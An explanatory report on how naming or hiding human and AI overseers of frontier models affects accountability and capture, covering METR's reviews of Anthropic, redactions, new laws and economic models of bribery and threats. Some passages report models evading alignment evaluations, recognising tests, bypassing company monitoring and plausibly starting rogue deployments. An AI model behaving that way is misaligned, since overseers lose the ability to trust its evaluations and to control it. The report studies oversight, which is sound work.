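# Accountability and capture risk for human and AI overseers of frontier models

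## Who oversees frontier AI models, and what is the trade-off?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. An overseer is any person, organisation or AI system that checks such a model or its developer and reports the findings. Naming an overseer involves a trade-off. People can hold a named overseer to account for bad work, but anyone who wants a different report also knows whom to bribe, threaten, flatter or shut out. An unnamed overseer is harder to target, but also harder to believe or correct.

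In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

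Anthropic held a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from an overseer's published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This does not show that Anthropic pressured METR, which could share its highest-level conclusions freely. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to decide whether to trust METR, and they can do that only because METR signed the report. Anthropic also knows who disagreed with it, and METR needs its consent to get inside access again.

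### Overseers, accountability and capture

Overseers do different jobs. An auditor verifies a developer's claims and practices against a standard. An evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do. A red-teamer looks for failures by acting as an adversary, for instance by writing prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. One organisation may hold several of these roles, and the press uses the terms loosely.

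Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes overseers by what they do rather than by job title. Some generate facts by running tests and reporting the results. Others judge what the known facts, most of which come from the developer, imply about risk. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they leave out, but doesn't mean it as an insult, because a developer with commercial secrets may accept no other kind of report. The distinction affects whether overseers need to be named. If an overseer publishes a test that others can rerun, the result can be credible even without a name attached. The credibility of a verdict such as "based on private facts, things look ok" depends largely on the reputation of whoever gives it.

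Accountability means that someone can make the overseer explain a report and that the overseer faces consequences if the report was careless or false. Capture means that the overseer's reports come to serve a party with a stake in them, through money, threats, access or shared outlook. This can happen without anyone lying. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them, but the mechanism is easy to recognise.

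The developer is the most obvious source of capture risk. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. They cite reports of developers limiting evaluators' access to model details and allowing them very little time. The risk depends on how much the overseer needs its relationship with the developer. Buck remarks that Redwood could survive losing its official dealings with developers. An organisation whose whole output depends on privileged access would be more vulnerable to pressure from them.

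Governments can capture overseers too. A government may want a domestic company cleared or a foreign rival rated poorly, and it controls licences, contracts and budgets. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the US government had an interest in the result, however good the testing was. Putting a government in charge of an overseer to protect it from developers therefore replaces some of the risk of capture by developers with a risk of capture by the government.

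Overseers can be captured through a shared social circle, even if nobody tries to influence them. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that the two groups share friends, professional networks and schools of thought, and risk becoming an ideological "monoculture". Withholding overseers' names does little to prevent this, since an overseer who already shares the developer's views can favour it without being bribed. Colleagues in such a small field may also guess who wrote an unsigned report.

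### Who does the checking

Developers' own staff check frontier models first, and they probably do the largest share of the checking overall. They run tests before release, monitor models in use and write the risk reports that outsiders review.

Among independent research organisations, METR tests for dangerous capabilities and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Redwood has reviewed OpenAI's training of its models' written reasoning. Other groups, including AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes an AI Safety Index, grade developers on public evidence alone. They don't need anyone's permission to do this, but relying on public evidence makes their grades less credible. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor mark for security because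 the company disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind then took the ratings less seriously.

Commercial firms, including Desai's company, Schellman, are moving into AI oversight quickly. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the AI certification company AIUC now jointly offer an established type of security audit combined with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture, and that tensions over publishing findings have already appeared. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

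The two best-known government bodies are CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. CAISI's position is unsettled. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies volunteer their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter noted that the order gave CAISI no role, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials would not publish their framework for frontier models. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the government is testing for.

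### What the rules require

The broadest American commitment is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

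It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd, because an auditor checks practice against a standard, yet each company may hire its auditor a month before the standard is due. Each company also writes that standard itself.

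Desai notes that the Accord also does not define a qualified assessor, independence or a conflict of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Legislators have mostly worked with a different mechanism, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American legislation as of October 2026 and found that only one enacted measure, Illinois's SB 315, requires developers to undergo an outside audit.

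| Rule | Status | Does it bind developers? | Who picks the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | No | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes: large frontier developers, every year | No designating body; auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A state agency designates IVOs; developers may use one or not |
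| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No; it binds auditors, who must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register but assigns nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026, as a pilot | No | The state approves up to five IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Not law; outlines two audits a year | CAISI would license the IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Not law; would bind very large frontier developers, twice a year | The Commerce Department would license the IVOs |
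| EU AI Act | In force since 2024 | Yes for safety testing; external evaluation rests mainly on a voluntary code | Usually the developer; the Commission for its own evaluations |

American states that now require an audit don't designate an auditor, which appears to leave the choice to the developer, and developers don't have to hire the overseers that states vet. The FRONTIER AI Act would combine mandatory audits with vetted auditors. But a licence would only determine who may do the work, so someone would still have to decide which independent verification organisation (IVO) is matched with which developer.

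Some smaller provisions directly affect accountability and capture. The Great American AI Act draft would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would protect careless overseers as well as honest ones facing developers with expensive lawyers. An Ohio bill, HB 628, would instead let the state revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This makes a favourable report worth money in court and gives developers more reason to want one.

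In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents, according to CGTN (2026). Developers can use their own staff for the testing. Provisions for external evaluation are mainly in the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign the code agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, and the signatory chooses the evaluator. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do so.

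### What it means to name an overseer

An overseer can be named to some parties and not others, and none of these rules treats "named" as a single condition. A developer may know who is checking its model while the public does not. The December commitments allow this. Each company has to hire an auditor by the end of the month, but none of the listed commitments requires it to announce which firm it hired. A regulator may also know names that the developer does not. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body supervising IVOs run security checks on them and their personnel, which would give that body a list of individuals that the developer need not see.

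Overseers with deeper access are harder to hide from the developer. Someone can test a released model anonymously through an ordinary customer account, but an embedded evaluator works in the developer's building and interviews its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this embedded arrangement, which gives the overseer the best view of a model but reveals the overseer's identity to the developer from the first day.

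If the developer learns an assessor's name before the report is final, it can put pressure on that person while the wording can still change. Disclosing the name only afterwards removes that opportunity and still leaves someone to answer questions, although the developer can retaliate by refusing the next contract. However, early naming makes it easier to challenge conflicts of interest. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins so that others can object, which is hard for outsiders to do if they don't know who the assessor is.

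An assessment can also be published under either a person's name or an organisation's. METR published its assessment of Anthropic under its own name and presented the headline estimate as the judgement of most of the staff who had worked on it. Using an organisation's name puts its reputation at stake and lets readers look up its track record. It also partly protects individual analysts, whether they were brave or sloppy. The organisation itself remains exposed, because a developer that dislikes the report can refuse access to everyone who works there.

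## Why would naming an overseer help and harm at once?

A named overseer is easier to hold to account but also easier to pressure. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these two effects interact.

### A self-interested overseer

Suppose a frontier model has a dangerous fault that careful testing would reveal. The overseer can test carefully and report the fault, or skip the testing and falsely declare the model safe. Assume for now that the overseer cares only about its own gains and losses.

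A false all-clear hurts the overseer only if someone discovers the error and traces it to its source. Discovery has probability d, and a discovered error is traced to the overseer with probability a. The overseer then loses R, which might be a contract, a licence or a reputation. The expected loss from a false report is therefore a·d·R.

A false report also has benefits. It saves c, the cost of careful work. It may bring a bribe or avert a threatened punishment, and B stands for the value of either. An interested party can deliver B only if it can identify and reach the overseer in time. The chance of that is p, the overseer's exposure. The overseer does honest work if

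a·d·R > p·B + c

Let R = 100, d = 0.3, B = 60 and c = 5.

| Arrangement | a | p | Expected blame (a·d·R) | Temptation (p·B + c) | Honest work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully named | 1 | 1 | 30 | 65 | No |
| Fully anonymous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Traceable but hard to reach | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 11 | Yes |

Naming an overseer lets people blame it for skipping work, but also lets them bribe or threaten it. A fully named overseer gives in to the bribe or threat, while a fully anonymous one skips the work to save 5 because nobody can blame it.

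Partial naming doesn't help if it moves both probabilities together. With a and p both at 0.5, the overseer weighs 15 of expected blame against a temptation of 35. When a equals p, the condition reduces to a·(d·R − B) > c, and no degree of naming satisfies it because d·R is 30 and B is 60. The trade-off arises only because attribution and exposure rise and fall together, which they don't have to do. Attribution requires that somebody able to punish bad work eventually learns the name, while exposure requires that the developer, or another party with a stake, learns it early enough to act. A trusted body that knew the name and kept it from the developer until the report was final could produce numbers like those in the last row.

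The table holds the bribe B fixed, but a real briber would choose its size. Any offer above 25 would lead the fully named overseer to file a false report. In the last row, the offer would have to exceed 220 because it would reach the overseer only one time in ten. With a major release at stake, a developer could probably offer a bribe larger than most penalties an individual faces, which makes low exposure especially valuable.

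Raising the discovery rate d above 0.65 would also make the fully named overseer honest, for instance by having other people recheck many of its reports. In theory, raising the penalty R above about 217 would do the same. But a heavy penalty for bad reports also lets developers pressure an honest overseer by accusing it of carelessness.

Most evaluators presumably have some professional conscience. Suppose lying also causes the overseer discomfort equal to 10, whether or not anyone finds out. The fully named overseer still fails, with 40 against 65, but the anonymous one now passes, with 10 against 5. A modest conscience outweighs laziness but may not outweigh a large bribe. Anonymity therefore does less damage among conscientious people than the table suggests, though readers still can't tell from an unsigned report whether its writer was conscientious.

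### Pressure that doesn't need a name

Some incentives affect even an anonymous overseer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts hold equity in frontier AI companies. An overseer who holds shares in the developer gains from a favourable report even if the developer never learns who wrote it. In the inequality, this gain appears beside c and is not multiplied by p. The paper recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs.

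A developer may also work out who reported it from the action that follows. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an authority that relies on a monitor's messages to decide when to act against a misbehaving agent, who can retaliate against the monitor. If the authority intervenes only after a complaint, each intervention reveals that the monitor complained, so the agent can threaten to retaliate after any intervention. According to the abstract of the later version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, an authority that responds too readily to complaints shuts down communication. The remedy is to make interventions a less reliable sign of a complaint, for example by sometimes intervening without one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first getting monitors to complain, then scaling up enforcement while ensuring that interventions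 reveal no more than before.

So few outsiders see inside an AI developer that leaving evaluators' names off a report may not protect them. If a regulator asks the developer about a flaw that only two evaluators could have found, the developer can narrow the source to those two.

### What a reader learns from an all-clear

Readers of a favourable report want to know how likely the model is to be safe. Let π be the chance they gave to safety beforehand, and let h be the chance that the overseer reports a danger that is really there. If a safe model always gets a clear report, Bayes' rule gives

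P(safe | clear) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − h))

If 800 of 1,000 models are safe, π = 0.8, and all 800 get clear reports. An overseer with h = 0.9 misses 20 of the 200 dangerous models, so 800 of its 820 clear reports (0.98) are right. An overseer with h = 0.3 misses 140, so 800 of its 940 clear reports (0.85) are right. Readers already put the probability that a model is safe at 0.8, so they learn very little from the second overseer's clear reports.

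An overseer's h depends on both its skill and its honesty. An overseer that finds nine in ten dangers but reports only a third of those it finds has an h of 0.3. An honest overseer that finds three in ten has the same h and gives readers the same protection.

Anonymity makes h hard to estimate because readers can't tell which reports came from the same overseer. They can look up a named overseer's earlier all-clears and see how those models turned out, but for unsigned reports they have to use the average for the whole pool. If half the overseers have an h of 0.9 and half have 0.3, the average is 0.6, and any clear report from the pool is worth 0.91. This gives careful overseers too little credit and careless ones too much, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

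Naming an overseer doesn't settle the matter quickly, because serious, confirmed dangers are rare and a short record may not contain any. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which mix simulated cases into examiners' routine work without telling them which cases are simulated. Examiners' results on the simulated cases would give a direct estimate of h, and the body running the test could know each examiner's name without publishing it. But the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist yet.

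Honest overseers can also have a low h because the tests are weak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward-seeking Anthropic model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus". Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it, even though it readily took part in a simulated cyberattack. The paper also reports that signs of suspected testing in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model rose from 2% to over 20% during training. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

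Closer access can raise h. During its pilot inside Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting relabelled AI agents' activity and let it bypass the company's monitoring entirely. METR said some of the vulnerabilities would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. But an embedded evaluator can't hide from the developer, so the same access can also push p towards 1.

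The formula also holds only if the overseer raises no false alarms. That is doubtful when someone wants a bad report, as a government might want one about a foreign rival's model. Warnings from an overseer in that position deserve less weight, but an all-clear can be unusually good evidence that the model is safe.

### Paying a supervisor more than silence is worth

Economists have studied bribed supervisors since Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In Tirole's model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor. Output depends on the worker's productivity and effort, but the owner sees only the output, so a productive worker can work less and blame poor conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the worker's productivity, which it can hide but not forge. The worker can secretly pay the supervisor to hide the proof, and both keep to the bargain.

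Tirole shows that the owner can do no better than a contract that makes such a bargain not worth making. The contract must pay the supervisor at least as much for handing over damaging proof as the worker would pay to suppress it. Bribery then never happens, but the owner still pays to prevent it. In the worked example, a reward above 35 for documenting the fault would make even the fully named overseer honest, so secrecy would be unnecessary.

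This solution works only if the party that wants the truth writes the supervisor's contract. In frontier AI the public wants the truth, but the developer usually sets the terms. Nobody in the owner's position can promise the overseer more for reporting a problem than the overseer would gain by staying silent.

Tirole's supervisor also can't invent evidence. A test that others can rerun comes close to meeting this condition, but a judgement that the overall risk is low or high does not. If the public rewarded alarming judgements, some overseers would exaggerate the risk. Redaction can also hide the evidence from readers.

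The supervisor in the original model gets its information without effort, but careful AI testing is expensive. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added supervision costs and a second kind of bargain, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. They found that the owner can ignore this second bargain if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That seems unlikely here, because *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier evaluations as costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access. An overseer that accepts a narrow scope, like the firm Desai describes, may never find anything to conceal, and its h is low even if it never lies.

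An authority can also keep an overseer's incentives secret while making its name public. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) consider an authority that randomises a monitor's incentives so that a briber doesn't know how large a bribe to offer. They show that this can help, but whether it is the best policy depends on what the briber and monitor already know about each other, which the authority can't observe.

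### Why threats make bribes cheaper

In Tirole's model, a supervisor can turn down a bribe and be no worse off. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) drops that assumption. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", is the question that drug cartels put to Colombian officials, who could take the bribe or be shot.

In their model, an official controls something that a pressure group wants. The group offers a bribe and threatens a punishment if the official refuses. Helping the group harms the official through a guilty conscience, the need for secrecy or the risk of getting caught. The official gives in when the bribe and the threatened punishment together at least match that harm. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 60. A group that can only bribe has to pay 60, but a group that can credibly threaten a punishment equivalent to losing 40 has to pay only 20. Under that threat,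 the official ends up 40 worse off than if the group had never appeared, whether or not they give in.

When influence costs less, groups whose stakes were too small to justify a full bribe start seeking it too, so corruption becomes more common. Threats also deter able people with good alternatives from taking the job, which lowers the average quality of officials. In AI oversight, pressure could therefore lower h by driving away the best evaluators, even if no overseer gives in.

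Threats can take few resources because a group only has to carry them out against people who refuse. Dal Bó and colleagues cite the Colombian guerrilla group FARC, which demanded in June 2002 that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned.

AI evaluators don't face anything like that, but the model also covers legal harassment and smear campaigns. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A developer loses little by withdrawing access, and may even save staff time, unless the law requires an evaluation or the public notices. A developer can also offer more access, so access serves as both a bribe and a threat.

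Paying overseers more is only a partial answer. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement but also suffered more criminal violence. When bribes stopped working, criminal groups turned to threats. An AI overseer with secure funding may likewise be harder to buy but still face lawsuits or attacks on its reputation.

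The draft Great American AI Act would give independent verification organisations immunity from lawsuits. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, immunity protects honest officials from malicious accusations but also shelters corrupt ones from true accusations. They conclude that it reduces capture where courts are bad at telling true accusations from malicious ones, and increases it where courts are good at this. But they assume that an accusation does no harm if the court throws it out. Legal fees could ruin a small evaluator even if it won its case against a large developer, so the argument for some protection is stronger than the model implies.

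Several other assumptions fit AI evaluation poorly. The pressure group always knows who the official is, so exposure is fixed at 1 and the model can't be used to study the effect of anonymity. Hiding the official would weaken both bribes and threats. The model also has only one pressure group, whereas an AI overseer may face a developer and a government that want opposite reports. That group makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but evaluators with rare skills have some bargaining power. Finally, people who avoid public office escape the pressure group in the model, but an AI evaluator's best alternative job is often at a developer.

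Being named can also protect an overseer. If a developer cuts off a well-known evaluator after a critical report, journalists may ask why. An anonymous evaluator can't complain in public without giving up its anonymity. Naming prominent overseers may therefore deter some threats from developers, even as it increases the overseers' exposure.

### When overseers want to look able

Naming overseers can distort their reports even without bribes or threats, because overseers care about their reputations. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who chooses between two actions. The right choice depends on a fact about which the expert has only a private hint. Neither the expert nor the employer knows whether the expert is able, and the expert wants only to appear able. The employer always sees whether the choice turned out well, and Prat asks whether the employer should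 also see which choice the expert made.

In Prat's example, able and weak experts are equally common, and the hidden fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A weak expert gets a hint that is no better than a coin toss. An able expert always gets a hint of 1 when the fact is 1, but gets a random hint when the fact is 0. A hint of 1 is therefore a sign of ability, since the chance that the expert is able is 3/5 after a hint of 1 and 1/3 after a hint of 0.

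If the employer sees the choice, choosing 1 never looks worse than choosing 0, whatever the truth turns out to be, so the expert ignores the hint, always chooses 1 and is right half the time. If the employer sees only success or failure, the expert looks most able by being right as often as possible, so the expert follows the hint and is right 5/8 of the time. In this case the employer also learns something about the expert's ability.

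The same logic can push an AI overseer towards clearing models. Suppose that four in five models are safe and half of overseers are able. Able overseers judge 95% of models correctly, and weak ones 85%. A finding of danger then counts slightly against the overseer, because weak overseers raise more false alarms. Observers who expect honest reports would put the chance that the overseer is able at 0.52 after an all-clear and 0.44 after a warning. If nobody ever learns whether the model is safe, an overseer who cares only about its reputation will suppress the warning.

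If the truth always comes out, honest reporting is better for an overseer's reputation. An overseer who has found a danger can expect a reputation of 0.44 after reporting it and 0.34 after giving the all-clear anyway, because the all-clear would probably turn out to be wrong. Prat's general result is that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". It is therefore safer for an employer to reveal who decided what when the consequences are easier to see.

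The consequences of AI oversight are often hard to see. If a developer responds to a warning by delaying or fixing the model, people may never find out whether the danger was real. A missed danger might surface only years later, or in a model that has changed since the test. Under these conditions d is also low, so publishing an overseer's name does little to hold them accountable for false reports and gives them a strong incentive to agree with everyone else.

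Prat's solution doesn't transfer directly, because the employer in the model can benefit from a decision without seeing it. An overseer's decision is the report, which is useless if nobody reads it. But an institution can hide which person reached which verdict, at least until outcomes are known. Prat notes that even countries with strong open-government laws allow this kind of short-term secrecy. Sweden, for example, doesn't let citizens obtain information about a public decision until officials have implemented it. Economists have since been able to test the theory on central banks, which have moved towards publishing how their committees reach decisions.

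## Have named AI evaluators been put under pressure?

Some have, although the clearest evidence concerns access, not bribes or threats. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers influenced one of its reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have contractual powers over what their evaluators can see and publish. Other allegations are harder to establish, including that METR is too close to Anthropic and the disputed claim that OpenAI retaliated against three of its own researchers. Nobody appears to keep systematic data on such pressure, and individual cases can't show how common it is. Pressure that works may also be the hardest to detect, because an evaluator who gives in has little reason to complain.

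### What METR acknowledged

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out while working on a task. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR judged that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

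The companies had no right to approve the report. METR called this an improvement over earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. But any company could leave the exercise silently at any time before approving the use of its non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report before that approval, so a company could apparently read its own results before deciding whether to stay.

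Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. If a fifth company, with the weakest monitoring of the five, had withdrawn after seeing its results, the report would have made the industry look better although no company had become safer. Readers would have been misled even if METR had written every sentence honestly.

Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a removal only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. It acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, without the report marking those removals. Participants also received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

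METR then said that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. It said it also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

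Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but METR mentioned these omissions while explaining how its relationships had affected its work. This suggests that it may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, which would be a mild form of capture under the definition used here, even without any threat or request. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour counts in its favour. However, the best evidence of influence on an AI evaluator comes from one that chose to disclose it, and others may have made similar choices without disclosing them.

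Leaving the names of METR's analysts off the report wouldn't have helped, because the companies had to know whom they were letting in and METR was worried about losing access as an organisation. Publishing the list of participating companies at the start would have done more, because no company could then have left unnoticed.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's later work at Anthropic gave it a closer view, but Anthropic kept more control over the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for use of their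 models. Brinsa adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other analyses of the scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The benchmark scores alone were therefore inconclusive, and METR also relied on internal evidence that the public can't see.

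Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and used it to remove most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR used its right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

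Redaction weakens accountability even when the overseer signs the report. If a METR analyst misread a confidential chart, almost no outsider could discover the mistake, so the chance of discovery (d in the earlier model) would fall. Anthropic could still discover it, but the company has more reason to complain about errors that make it look bad than about errors that make it look good, so the errors left uncorrected are likely to favour it.

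METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. In its review of the company's August risk report, METR said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR also thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the speed-up than "less than two". This is evidence that Anthropic didn't control METR's conclusions. The finding of rapid acceleration is weaker evidence of independence than the criticism of Anthropic's public wording, because only the finding supported an argument that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already been making, that AI's growing role in building new AI is a reason to slow the industry down.

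Bot Mutiny reports two other episodes that bear on METR's independence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. This limited what METR could examine, though it doesn't establish that Anthropic had something to hide. Separately, a member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict of interest review the person's work. METR also said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

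### Anthropic's reasons, and Parliament's request

Anthropic justified the redactions by citing the risk of speeding up other developers. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more broadly for showing evidence to evaluators but not to everyone. Some safety information could help people misuse AI, and some is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic wants evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

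If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up could do harm. But redacting them also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider who can't see the redacted passages can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full text of METR's report by 4 December. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne offered the company the alternative of explaining each cut. Anthropic did neither. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't provide the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off, and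 one that we continue to assess".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that commercial sensitivity could justify keeping material out of the public report, but argued that it didn't rule out showing the material to a committee in private. He also said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

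Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given. A committee might leak the data, and its members may lack the expertise to interpret it, but giving them a confidential copy wouldn't itself disclose anything to competitors. If Anthropic refuses again, the public will have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that even a parliamentary committee can't inspect.

An anonymous evaluator would have been in a worse position, because Anthropic could have removed the same passages from an unsigned report and readers would have had no known organisation to trust instead.

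### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic changed its arrangements with METR in October, while METR was still studying acceleration. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged communications and information about the models' internal design. METR keeps the six separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

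Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what information evaluators need for a narrow study, and they need its approval to publish. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove information in agreed categories, but they may say publicly whether they think each removal was justified. METR is in the top tier, with access close to an employee's and the same publication rights as the middle tier. Anthropic's other partners all have narrower access and weaker rights than METR.

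Anthropic still decides whether information falls into a protected category. METR can object in public, but it can't publish the information and let readers judge. METR's protection therefore depends on its willingness to complain about a company whose cooperation it needs. That same need had made it reluctant to contest redactions earlier in the year.

METR's reviews under older terms show that a developer can hold extensive powers over a review without using them. On 20 October, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on the risk that models might act against their developer's intentions. 春夏冬 notes that Anthropic could have blocked this review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR said the company's comments led only to minor wording changes and improvements to one experiment's method.

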